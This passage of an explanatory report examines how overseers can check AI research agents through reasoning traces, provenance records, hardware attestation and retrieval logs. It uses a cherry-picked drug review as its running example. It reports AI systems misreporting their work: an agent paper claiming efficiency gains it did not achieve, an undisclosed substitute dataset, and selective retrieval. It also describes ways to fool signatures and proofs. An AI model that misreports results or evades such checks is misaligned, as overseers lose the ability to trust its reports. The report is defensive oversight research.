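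All three OpenAI jurors accepted the analysis with the impossible mechanism, which concerned a program written in C. In C, a null character marks the end of a piece of text. DeepSeek-14B claimed that extra null characters inside the text would make the program reserve too little memory, so copying the text would overflow the space. But the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the space is large enough.

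A second human expert relabelled the DeepSeek-14B analyses using exactly the same material as the jury. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The two experts reached 0.56 with each other, while the jury reached only about 0.15 with either of them. The material evidently contained information that the jury failed to use.

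Access therefore helps only if the reviewer can use it. Before relying on such a jury, an overseer could give it analyses with known errors and count how many errors it catches. Newer models may well do better, as Li and colleagues expect, but an overseer would have to test them too.

### Four properties that need separate evidence

Li and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the model's internal computation, through its trace and answer, to the overseer's verdict. They distinguish four properties along the way:

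- *Reasoning visibility* means that an observer can see some form of the reasoning.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness* is another name for faithfulness, the match between trace and computation.
- *Mechanistic localizability* means that researchers can isolate a compact part of that computation and predictably change the model's behavior by altering it.
- *Behavioral monitorability* means that a particular monitor can detect a particular problem more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases it has not seen before.

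The traces in the security experiment were visible, and there was some evidence that they were faithful. When the researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to identifying vulnerabilities, DeepSeek-14B changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. But the jury still did a poor job of judging the analyses. If the researchers had blamed unfaithful traces, they might have tried to improve the traces when the weak point was the jury.

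Another experiment had nearly the opposite result. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer to a question, and the model sometimes switched to it. GPT-5.4 received the question, the trace, the final answer and the answer key, and correctly identified whether the model had switched in all 22 test cases. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the switch failed.

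That perfect score doesn't show that the trace was useful. In these cases the influenced answers matched the professor's and the others matched the key, so anyone could have sorted them using only the final answers. Luo and colleagues' study doesn't include this kind of comparison, so it doesn't show which of the extra materials the auditor needed.

None of the four properties concerns whether the input data was correct, because the reasoning starts inside the model, after the data has arrived. The hospital's dosing system could have all four and still work from the mistyped weight.

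### Running the work as well as reading it

A reviewer who can't judge an explanation may still be able to test it. For security analyses, Li and colleagues suggest running the reported exploit to see whether it works. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week project in which AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents shared their code and data and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code.

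*FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrication in automated research in a way that suits this approach. A paper contains a fabrication if its methods differ from what the code does or its results differ from what the code produces. A reviewer using this definition could catch Agent Laboratory's undisclosed dataset, because the paper implied one set of data and the code used another.

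The same check would miss a spreadsheet of invented patients that somebody supplied before the analysis began, because the paper, the code and the results would all agree. To catch it, the reviewer would have to find out where the spreadsheet came from.

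## Provenance: recording where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. For a spreadsheet of patients, somebody measured the patients and typed in the numbers, and a program may have converted units or deleted duplicates before the analysis began. A full record gives the source of each piece of data, the person or device that collected it and when, each change since then, and who was responsible for each change.

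For the child's weight, such a record would list a nurse's reading from the ward scale at 9:14 and a clerk's entry in the database at 9:40. An overseer who doubted the 82 could then look for the nurse's note, where the number is still 28. If the record gave only the name of the database, the overseer would not know to look for the note.

A provenance record covers what happened to the data before the AI system read it. Attestation checks whether the model received that same data, and retrieval logs record how the system searched for it.

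### One study in the W3C model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, has a general format for provenance records, called PROV. *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities are things, such as a file or a printed book. Activities happen over time and use or produce entities. Agents are the people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility.

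Suppose that one of the three favourable studies in the drug review reports on patients whom a hospital measured and a university analysed. In PROV's notation, without the prefixes that a full file needs, its record could look like this:

```
entity(measurements)
entity(study)
agent(hospital)
agent(university)
activity(analysis, 2024-03-04T09:00:00, 2024-03-08T17:00:00)
wasAttributedTo(measurements, hospital)
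wasAssociatedWith(analysis, university)
used(analysis, measurements)
wasGeneratedBy(study, analysis)
wasDerivedFrom(study, measurements)
```

The first five lines list the entities, the agents and an activity with its start and end times. The other lines connect them by recording that the hospital is responsible for the measurements and the university for the analysis, which used the measurements and produced the study. If a program later converted the study from PDF to text, the conversion would be another activity. A conversion that dropped a minus sign could make a bad result look good, and an overseer could use the record to trace the text back to the PDF.

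PROV can also record when something stopped being valid. A hospital could mark last year's dosing guideline as expired, and a retrieval system could then filter it out.

Most of the details are optional, though. A valid PROV record can include when a study appeared without naming who or what produced it. W3C also doesn't specify how to decide whether one thing derives from another. In its example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint even though the painter used it. Likewise, if an AI system opens a study but ignores it, the system's output doesn't derive from that study.

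### Why, where and how an answer came out of a database

When an answer comes from a database query, software can work out its provenance automatically. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains three kinds of provenance using the example of a small travel website. One table lists agencies with their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query retrieves the name and phone number of every agency that runs boat tours, and one of the answers is BayTours, 415-1200.

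Why-provenance lists each set of records that is enough to produce the answer. BayTours runs boat tours to Santa Cruz and to Monterey, so there are two sets, each with the agency's record and one of the tours. If somebody deleted one of the tours, BayTours would still be in the results.

Where-provenance identifies the cell that a value came from. For example, BayTours' phone number came from the phone column of its record in the table of agencies.

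How-provenance is a formula that shows the ways of reaching the answer. If *a* is the agency's record and *s* and *m* are the records of the two tours, the formula is *a·s* + *a·m*. Multiplication joins records that the query used together, and addition separates alternative ways of reaching the answer.

The formula can also show that a query used one record twice. A second query lists the cities where each agency offers tours, on the assumption that every agency offers some in its home city. BayTours appears under San Francisco with the formula *a*² + *a·c*, where *c* is a cable car tour. The *a*² means that the first route used the agency's own record twice and no tour record.

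In the dosing example, where-provenance would trace the 82 to one cell in the patient database. It would not apply to the 820, because the system calculated that number instead of copying it. Why-provenance for the 820 would list the weight and the dosing rule.

All three kinds depend on how somebody wrote the query. If BayTours' name is in both tables, two queries that always return the same results may copy it from different tables. A language model that reads three studies and writes a paragraph doesn't run a query, so software cannot derive the paragraph's provenance in this way.

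### Linking each claim to a passage

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents build this record as they write. They argue that a log of actions is not enough. Their example is The AI Scientist, the predecessor of one of the systems that Luo and colleagues tested. It tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23 percent more computation, and its paper still reported better efficiency. The logs showed what the system had run, but outside evaluators needed hours to work out how it had gone from that result to the claim of better efficiency.

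In the proposed record, each claim in a report links back through the reasoning steps to specific passages in the sources. Each link is labeled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite", and a "supports" link also has a strength from 0 to 1. Ordinary citations have no such labels, and many don't support the claims they are attached to. Rasheed and colleagues cite research that found citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent across deep research systems.

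They suggest four measures of how well an overseer can audit a report. The last column applies these measures to the drug review, assuming the review describes its three favourable studies correctly.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Drug review |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to a source, divided by all claims | 1 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough, divided by all citations | 1 |
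| Contradiction transparency | Contradictions between sources that the report mentions, divided by all contradictions between sources | Undefined, because the three studies agree |
| Audit effort | Average minutes that an expert needs to check a claim | Probably low |

The cherry-picked review scores very well because the third measure, contradiction transparency, counts only contradictions between sources the agent retrieved. The agent never opened an unfavourable study, so it had no contradiction to report. If it had opened one and left it out of the report, its contradiction transparency would be 0.

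Rasheed and colleagues argue that better models won't make such records unnecessary, because readers need to know which source supports which claim even when the report is right. That seems correct. Their claim that the records would save more checking time than they take to build is less well supported, because they illustrate the measures on one small example and don't test them on working agents. The agent would also write the reasoning steps in the record, and these could be as unfaithful as any other trace. The links to passages are more useful to an overseer, as long as the overseer can open the passages and compare them with the claims.

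### Data that nobody collected

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes documenting a whole dataset by asking its makers why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. The answers mostly concern the data in the set, but the selection of the ten studies in the drug review also depended on earlier choices, such as which trials to fund, finish and publish.

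Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, want drug developers to also record which compounds they chose not to test. Models that predict a compound's safety learn from compounds that laboratories have tested. Chemists rejected many others before testing, often because the structure looked dangerous, and left little or no data about them. AI systems that design molecules now propose compounds like the rejected ones, and the safety models must judge them with almost no relevant evidence.

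Exclusion provenance is the record of why results don't exist or are unavailable. A register would list the reason for dropping each compound, the evidence, the version of the rule that applied and any override of that rule. It would separate safety concerns from failed synthesis, weak effects and commercial decisions. It would also distinguish studies that nobody ran from those that a company finished but kept private.

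Dunn and Beltran give a hypothetical example. In the past, 8 percent of the compounds chemists proposed belonged to a group they avoided because the body might turn them into harmful substances. Only 1 percent of the fully tested compounds belonged to it. A new AI system proposes 15 percent from this group, just under twice the earlier share of proposals. Somebody with only the test results would compare 15 with 1 and might think that such proposals had become fifteen times as common. Calculating the true ratio requires a count of everything that chemists proposed, including what they rejected.

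Records of abandoned compounds can also expose weaknesses in safety tests. In one study that Dunn and Beltran describe, researchers ran two laboratory tests on 51 compounds that a company had dropped because of liver toxicity. Neither test found a problem with 13 of them, which the researchers could not have learned from an archive of successful compounds.

A missing result doesn't mean a compound is harmful, since the old rule may have been too cautious. Dunn and Beltran have not yet shown that a register improves decisions. They propose an experiment comparing decisions made with and without one, and would narrow or drop the requirement if it brought no benefit.

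### Signed records for media files

Anyone who can edit a provenance record can falsify it, so some records have digital signatures. The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A camera or program attaches a manifest to a file that records what made the file, when, and how it was edited. The manifest also contains a hash of the file's protected content, and a digital signature covers the whole manifest.

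C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications in February. IPTC (2025), a standards body for the news industry, reported that France Télévisions had begun signing its daily news broadcasts. But signed files are still rare on news sites. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) examined 7,350 images from 477 news sites on November 1 and found C2PA manifests on 0.54 percent, or about 40 images. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes a July check that found only 15. OpenAI had signed six of these and IPTC four. The rest came from Adobe and the design company Canva, and none came from a camera maker.

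The standard also suits pictures better than the text that research agents mostly read. In January 2026, the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) noted that C2PA could cover text only in formats such as Office documents and PDFs. Version 2.3 of the standard, from the same month, extends it to plain text documents.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found serious security flaws in the standard and in products that use it. They could replace a file's timestamp without detection because nothing in the signed data refers to it. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which had stored the location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect. A checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

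In another case, a user got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, which is used to verify its signatures, in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked the image, Adobe's tool still showed the signature as valid, while another tool showed it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Genuine files can also fail the check. An unaltered image from the Arizona Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporated some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns.

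Even an accurate provenance record is useless to software that can't read it. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a test in which a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* traces some of the failures to incompatible records. For example, Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's.

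### When the record is genuine and the document is false

Even if engineers fixed all these flaws, a university could still invent the patients in a drug study, sign the paper and publish a complete provenance record. Every signature and hash would pass, and the overseer would know for certain that the study came from the university, but not that its data was false.

C2PA does not try to prevent this. According to its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the standard should judge only whether provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, not whether the data is good or bad. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) likewise explains that a valid signature ties a statement to a key but doesn't make the statement true. Young and colleagues conclude that trust in the content depends on how far the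 reader trusts the signer.

Knowing who signed a document still helps. The research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested accepted more false conclusions from documents that looked like academic papers than from social media posts. A known journal's signature is much harder to imitate than the look of a paper, so an overseer could weigh sources by who produced them rather than by how they look.

Provenance can also reveal that several documents have one origin. Suppose the four favourable drug studies all analysed the same patients. PROV records would trace all four to one set of measurements, and an overseer might then count them as a single study. With the six unfavourable studies, the average becomes

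(6 × −0.5 + 1 × 0.5) / 7 ≈ −0.36,

compared with −0.1 before. This works only if the records go back far enough. If each record stopped at the published paper, the four studies would look independent.

When somebody finds an error, the same links help limit the damage. If a hospital learns that a scale has been reading two kilograms too high since March, it can follow the records from the scale to each weight, and from each weight to each dose. If a doctor copied a weight into an email, the hospital could not use the records to trace a dose based on that copy.

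A record that software writes automatically can also expose fabrication. Agent Laboratory's invented dataset would appear in such a record as the output of the system's own code, with no link to the data the researchers supplied.

### Missing, self-declared and confidential records

Most data arrives with an incomplete record or none. IPTC's *About Metawatch* found that 89.3 percent of editorial images had no embedded metadata in September 2026, up from 80 percent in a 2018 study. Even one missing field can matter. Cheney and colleagues recall that in September 2008 Google News promoted an undated, several-year-old article about United Airlines' near-bankruptcy. Investors took it for current news, and the company's share price plunged.

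An overseer who rejected every image without metadata would therefore discard about nine in ten images, most of them presumably genuine. A missing record is more suspicious when the source normally provides one. If France Télévisions signs all its daily news broadcasts, an unsigned clip that supposedly comes from one deserves a closer look, although a website may have stripped the signature.

Many records are also written by the people who made the data. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA likewise certifies products largely on companies' own reports, without examining how the products work. PROV helps a little because a record can have its own provenance, showing who wrote it and when. Records from separate parties are stronger evidence, because a university could not convincingly invent patients unless its account matched the hospital's admissions and the pharmacy's deliveries.

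Confidentiality is a reason to record less, since a detailed history can reveal a patient's identity or a company's failed projects. C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons, and it allowed parts of a file to be left unprotected so that people could remove a location later. Both choices made forgery easier. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend additional signatures for such removals, so that the rest of the file stays protected.

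A record need not include the confidential data itself. PROV can refer to a restricted document by an identifier, so an overseer can know that the document exists without seeing its contents. For company secrets, Dunn and Beltran suggest confidential reviews, independent audits and secure data environments. They would let companies keep compound structures and reasons for rejection private, but if a model has a decisive role, at least one authorised party must be able to examine the evidence behind it.

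## Attestation: proving which inputs a model was given

A company that must keep its study data confidential can show a regulator which files its AI system read by providing an attestation, a signed statement that a given computation used given inputs. The signer may be a computer chip, the company that hosts the model or an independent witness, and the regulator has to decide how far to trust the signer. Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted signer, but they take much more computing.

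A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the machine's owner. It encrypts the program's memory, and it can use a key that never leaves the hardware to sign a statement about which program is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make chips that provide this environment, and the large cloud companies rent them out.

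### One attested run of the drug review

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a protocol for running a language model on documents that several parties want to keep private. Suppose that a company uses it for the drug review. The studies belong to different laboratories, and the overseer may not read them, but each laboratory has published a hash of its own study. A run would go as follows:

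1. The overseer sends the company a new random number, called a nonce. Every signed statement must include it, so the company cannot pass off a statement from an earlier run.
2. The company loads the program that will run the model, and the hardware hashes the program's code. The overseer compares this hash, known as a measurement, with that of a version that someone trustworthy has inspected.
3. The program hashes the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and signs the result.
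4. The laboratories send their studies in encrypted form. The program decrypts and hashes them inside the protected memory, so nobody can swap a file between the hashing and the reading. It then signs the hashes.
5. The model reads the prompt and the studies and writes its answer.
6. The program signs a final statement that ties everything together.

In simplified notation, the three signed statements are:

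```
model measurement    M = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)
input commitment     I = Sign(Hash(studies), nonce)
proof of inference   P = Sign(Hash(prompt, I, M, output), nonce)
```

Since the last hash includes both M and I, nobody can attach the proof to a different model or a different set of studies.

To verify the run, the overseer first checks that the signature traces back to the chip makers' certificates and that the nonce is correct. Because it has the answer, the overseer can recompute the answer's hash and compare it with the signed one. For the studies, it compares the signed hashes with the ones the laboratories published. If the prompt is confidential too, its owner has to publish a hash of it in the same way.

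A successful check proves that this model, given this prompt and these studies, produced this answer. If the program treats the reasoning trace as part of the output, the overseer also knows that the trace is the model's own text and not another model's summary. The check does not prove that the studies are true or that the model reasoned well.

### How one altered study breaks the check

Suppose the system read four studies, A to D, and the overseer has permission to read only C. The program can combine the hashes in pairs, a structure known as a Merkle tree:

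```
AB   = Hash(Hash(A), Hash(B))
CD   = Hash(Hash(C), Hash(D))
root = Hash(AB, CD)
```

The program signs only the root. The overseer gets study C from its laboratory, and Hash(D) and AB from the company. The overseer can use these to compute Hash(C), then CD, then the root, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the company deleted a side effect from C before the model read it, the laboratory's copy gives a different root and the check fails. Hash(D) and AB reveal nothing about the other three studies, as long as a random string was added to each study before hashing.

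This works only if the overseer has the laboratory's copy or its published hash. The chip would also sign the root of a set containing the altered study, because the hardware has no information about what C should contain. Duddu and He use such trees to cover many parties' questions and answers with one signature, and to commit to whole databases.

They measured low overhead on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, run on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Hashing the weights took about a minute and was done only once, and the signed statements then added less than 0.2 percent to each run. Benchmarks they cite show that running a model inside protected hardware makes it up to 7 percent slower. The models they tested were far smaller than the leading ones, but they expect the method to extend to larger models spread over several chips.

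Keeping the studies secret takes more work than proving that the model read them, because the model's answers can reveal what they contain. In one of Duddu and He's tests, hostile questions got unprotected models to repeat sensitive details word for word in 57 to 100 percent of cases. Extra training and a second model that checked each answer cut this to about 1 percent, but the check took 8.6 seconds, compared with two or three for the answer.

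### When a valid proof covers a weak program

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether verification catches tampering. They put a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's messages, inside Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of protected hardware. They then altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the agent's response. Verification detected the tampering in all 210 attempts.

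Responses took 25 to 38 percent longer with the enclave than without it, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the agent.

One of the guardrails caught only 54 percent of the unsafe messages in a test set. An attestation that the guardrail ran would have been valid even for the messages it missed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

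The attestation also did not cover the model. The agent used GPT-5.1, which ran on outside servers, so the enclave could attest only to the messages it sent and received. The same problem arises with most leading models, because users cannot choose the program that runs the model.

### Receipts and gateways for hosted models

In *AEX*, Yongjie Guan (2026) proposes that each answer from a hosted model come with a signed receipt. The software that sends a request hashes it, including any documents in it. The provider or a trusted intermediary then signs a statement linking this hash to the hash of the answer. If an intermediary legitimately rewrites the request, perhaps to add a company's standard instructions, it signs its own receipt for the change. If a change has no receipt, the hashes won't match.

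Guan cites an audit that gives one reason for such receipts. The auditors studied unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers, and about 46 percent of the endpoints they evaluated failed a test of the model's identity.

According to Guan, the receipt shows only that a trusted issuer signed a particular request and answer as a pair. It does not show that the answer is true, that the provider used particular weights, or that there were no hidden prompts or retrieval. If the provider's own servers fetched the three favourable studies, the hash of the request would not cover them. If the studies were in the request, an overseer who is not allowed to see them could not recompute the hash, because AEX hashes a request's messages together.

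Many companies also reach hosted models through a gateway, a service that passes each request to one of several providers. The gateway's operator can read the documents, alter them or quietly switch to a cheaper model. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites a study of 428 similar services, which found that some inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned.

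Wang and Tian move the part of the gateway that handles requests into a Nitro Enclave, where the operator can't read or change them. The client lists the permitted providers and models and the conditions for switching between them. The enclave signs a record of every attempt, along with hashes of the request and the complete answer. When Wang and Tian deleted a failed first attempt from a record to make the backup provider look like the first choice, the client's software rejected the record.

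The enclave completed 30 live requests to a model identified as GPT-5.5. The client still has to trust the provider, because the enclave can record which model it requested but not which one the provider ran.

### Proving that a website delivered a page

An agent's operator could invent a web page and claim that the agent had downloaded it. TLS, the usual web encryption, lets the agent check that it has reached the right server, but doesn't prove to anyone else what the server sent. Both ends share the same secret keys, so the operator could forge a record of the session afterwards.

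*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses a web proof, in which an independent notary holds part of the keys. The operator's machine and the notary must cooperate to complete the connection, but only the operator's machine can read the page. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the session. The operator can then reveal chosen parts of the page and keep the rest secret, including any passwords. Some systems can also prove a single fact about a hidden value. *TrustedARI* (2026), a paper on routing services for agents, gives the example of proving that an age is above 18.

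The overhead depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the method also works for calls to the largest hosted models. In Grigor and colleagues' tests, a call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 4.6 seconds directly and 5.3 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation it took 8.9 seconds, because each call resends the whole conversation. Page length limits the method more than delay does. The public notary they used accepted pages of up to 16 kilobytes, or roughly 2,500 words, and their own accepted up to 64 kilobytes, so many journal articles would not fit.

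A faster option is to send the traffic through a program in protected hardware, which signs what passes through it. This added at most about 20 percent to the time, but the program handles everything in readable form, so the method suits public data such as share prices better than medical records.

Proof that a server delivered a page does not show that the model read it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a design in which a single proof covers both steps. The proof ties the hash of the delivered data to the agent program's computation, so the operator can't download one page and process another. An overseer with a web proof and an attested run could also compare their hashes, provided that both cover exactly the same text.

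### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince anyone that a specified computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data it used. The provider commits to the model's weights and the inputs, then rewrites the model's calculations as a very large set of equations. The proof shows that the provider knows values that satisfy all of these equations.

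The verifier can check the model's calculation without repeating it. Much of a language model's calculation consists of long sums, and a technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round the prover has to answer a random challenge, and a prover who has claimed a wrong total will almost certainly fail one.

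Producing the proof takes much longer than verifying it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list a 2024 system in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce the same kind of proof for a model about half that size, and 2.4 seconds to verify it.

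Newer systems are much faster. In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues considered such proofs practical only for tiny models. By November 2026, Xia and colleagues listed a system from the company Attestable that proves the output of Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights, at 53 tokens per second on one H100, fast enough for a conversation. However, that is the largest model on their list, and users of a closed model would depend on its provider to produce the proofs.

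A provider can also mislead an overseer with a valid proof. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's structure but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof is valid because the provider did run the committed weights. For a model with public weights, an overseer can catch this by computing the commitment from the published file and comparing it with the provider's.

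| Method | Whom the overseer must trust | Measured cost | Use with large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested run, from Duddu and He | The chip makers and whoever inspected the program | Under 0.2% for the signed statements, plus up to 7% for the protected hardware | Tested on 7 to 9 billion weights |
| AEX receipt, from Guan | The issuer | 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to verify, with a simulated provider | Any hosted model whose provider or gateway adopts it |
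| Attested gateway, from Wang and Tian | Amazon's hardware, the gateway program and the provider | About 0.4 milliseconds per request, measured outside the enclave | Yes, with 30 live requests |
| Web proof, from Grigor and colleagues | The notary and the web server | 1.2 to 1.8 times the normal time at first, and 1.9 to 7.9 times by the 32nd message | Yes, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others |
| Zero-knowledge proof, from Xia and colleagues | No signer, only the cryptography and the software that implements it | From 803 seconds per pass to 53 tokens per second | Up to 31 billion weights |

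### Studies that never reached the model

In the original drug review, an input commitment to the three favourable studies would pass every check, because it contains no information about the seven other studies the program never received.

The company could also repeat the run and hide the results it dislikes. If it picked three studies at random each time, only 4 of the 120 possible choices would contain three favourable studies, so it would need 30 runs on average to get one. It could then show the overseer only that run, with a valid proof. The company could use the same nonce in every run, so the nonce would not prevent this unless the program also limited the number of runs. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop an operator from suppressing or selecting results, and Wang and Tian do not promise complete logs either.

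Committing to the whole candidate pool before the search begins would help. The company publishes the number of studies and the root of a Merkle tree that covers all ten. The attested run then shows that the three studies given to the model came from this pool. The overseer knows that seven others exist, and the company can no longer replace them or claim that it never had them. An auditor can later ask the company to reveal any of the seven, or a random few.

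Duddu and He go further with a "proof of oblivious access". Their program reads every record of a committed database in a fixed order, and the model writes a short note on each one, then answers from those notes. The program signs the root, the number of records in the database and the number it read. If both numbers are ten and the root matches, the overseer knows that the model received all ten studies.

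The method is meant to hide which records mattered to a question, but it also rules out the kind of selection that spoiled the drug review. Each record took two or three seconds in tests, so answering one question from a database of 100,000 records would take between two and four days. The model could still leave an unfavourable result out of its notes.

No commitment can show that the pool was complete. If the company left out the six unfavourable studies before it published the root, the program would correctly report that it had read four records out of four. The overseer would need to compare the pool with an outside list, such as a public register of drug trials.

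### Stolen keys and mistyped weights

Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign statements about runs that never happened, and those statements would pass all of the overseer's checks. Grigor and colleagues note that protected hardware remains vulnerable to such attacks. Duddu and He's guarantees don't cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, and Wang and Tian exclude physical attacks as well.

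The risk is greatest when the company under review owns the machine, because the company then has physical access and a motive. An overseer could require the run to take place in another organisation's data centre. Web proofs don't depend on such chips, but a notary that colluded with the operator could help forge a session. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role among several independent organisations.

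Even perfect hardware protects data only after it arrives, so an attested dosing system would still use the mistyped weight. Signing the data earlier can catch some of these errors. If the ward scale signed its reading of 28 kilograms, the clerk's 82 would not match it. But a badly adjusted scale would sign a wrong weight, and the software on a signing device can also be a weak point. *Aegon* (2026), a design for recording how AI systems access content, uses keys stored in a phone's secure chip. The phone can prove that the key is in the chip but not that the app using it is unmodified, so an altered app on a genuine phone could get a false reading signed.

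If a nurse types in a parent's guess of a child's weight, there is no earlier reading to sign, so the hospital would have to weigh the child to get one.

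## Retrieval logging: recording what the system searched, saw and opened

An attested run can prove that the model received three particular studies, but not how the system chose them. For that, an overseer needs a retrieval log of each search, what it returned, what the system opened and when it stopped searching.

### What a log should contain

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a research system that keeps each search response as an "evidence snapshot". The snapshot includes the query, any rewritten version of it, and the identifiers and scores of the documents found. For production use, the paper recommends also recording the time, the version of the index (the searchable catalogue of the collection) and which evidence the system selected or ignored. An overseer would want a few more fields:

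| Field | What an overseer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Query, in its original and rewritten forms | Whether the search favoured one side |
| Time | Whether a document was current, and what the system had already read |
| Index version | Whether a repeated search covers the same collection |
| Filters | Which documents the settings removed |
| Documents offered, with rank and score | What the system could have opened |
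| Documents opened, and which passages reached the model | What the model had in front of it |
| Hash or stored copy of each document | Whether the text has changed since |
| Reason for stopping | Whether the system hit a limit or ended the search itself |

The log needs only a hash of a published study, because a library will still have the text. It needs a full copy of a news page, which may change within the hour. Developers whose search results arrive encrypted can log titles and addresses but can't keep a readable copy.

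### A log of the drug review

Suppose a search service holds the ten studies of the drug. In the log below, F1 to F4 are the favourable studies and U1 to U6 are the unfavourable ones, though a real log would use neutral identifiers. Each search returns five ranked studies with their scores.

```
1  09:00:02  SEARCH  "trials of the drug"    index v12, 10 studies
             filter:  English only, removed U6
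             offered: F1 0.91, U1 0.90, U2 0.88, F2 0.86, U3 0.85
2  09:00:09  OPEN    F1  full text  hash 4be1...  copy stored
3  09:00:31  SEARCH  "benefits of the drug"  index v12, 10 studies
             filter:  English only, removed U6
             offered: F2 0.93, F3 0.92, F4 0.88, U1 0.74, U4 0.71
4  09:00:38  OPEN    F2  full text  hash 90c7...  copy stored
5  09:00:52  OPEN    F3  full text  hash d25a...  copy stored
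6  09:01:10  STOP    model ended search, 3 of 20 permitted studies opened
```

The reasoning trace names three studies and describes each correctly. The log answers several questions that the trace does not:

| Question | Answer from the log |
|---|---|
| How many studies did the system leave unopened? | Seven of ten |
| Did it come across unfavourable ones? | Yes, the searches offered U1 to U4 and it opened none of them |
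| Did its searching become one-sided? | Its second query asked only about benefits, after it had opened a favourable study |
| Could any study never have reached it? | U5 ranked too low both times, and the language filter removed U6 |
| Did it run out of room? | No, it could have opened 17 more |

The log doesn't record why the system skipped U1, which scored only 0.01 below F1. If the log also recorded how likely the system was to open each study, an overseer could estimate what the whole pool supports. The count of ten comes from the search service, so studies missing from the index would not appear in the log.

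### Who should write the log

A model that lists its own searches afterwards may omit some or invent others. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, is a better choice for keeping the log, but it also makes mistakes. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 unaltered harness records and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Some lacked some of the model's tool calls, and others attributed the harness's text to the model. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33, so the overall rate may not apply to other harnesses. In the drug review, a dropped call could have left the query about benefits out of the log.

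The search service's log is stronger evidence, because the company running the agent cannot edit it. But it records only what the service sent, not which results the company's software filtered out afterwards or why the search ended. An overseer therefore needs both logs, and each search in one should also appear in the other.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of what comparing an agent's log with other systems' records can reveal. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window. The mail gateway delivered the email, but the server that issues approvals has no record of an approval for it. Someone who saw only the agent's log could easily have believed the firm.

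Zhao argues that, before looking at any results, an auditor should fix the exact claim, the records that would settle it, who writes those records and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Suppose the company claims that its system opened every study the search offered. U1 alone contradicts this. To support such a claim, the auditor would also need evidence that the log was complete. The search service would have no record of any studies the agent downloaded directly from a journal's website, so the company would have to route all of the agent's traffic through one gateway.

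### How chained hashes reveal a deletion

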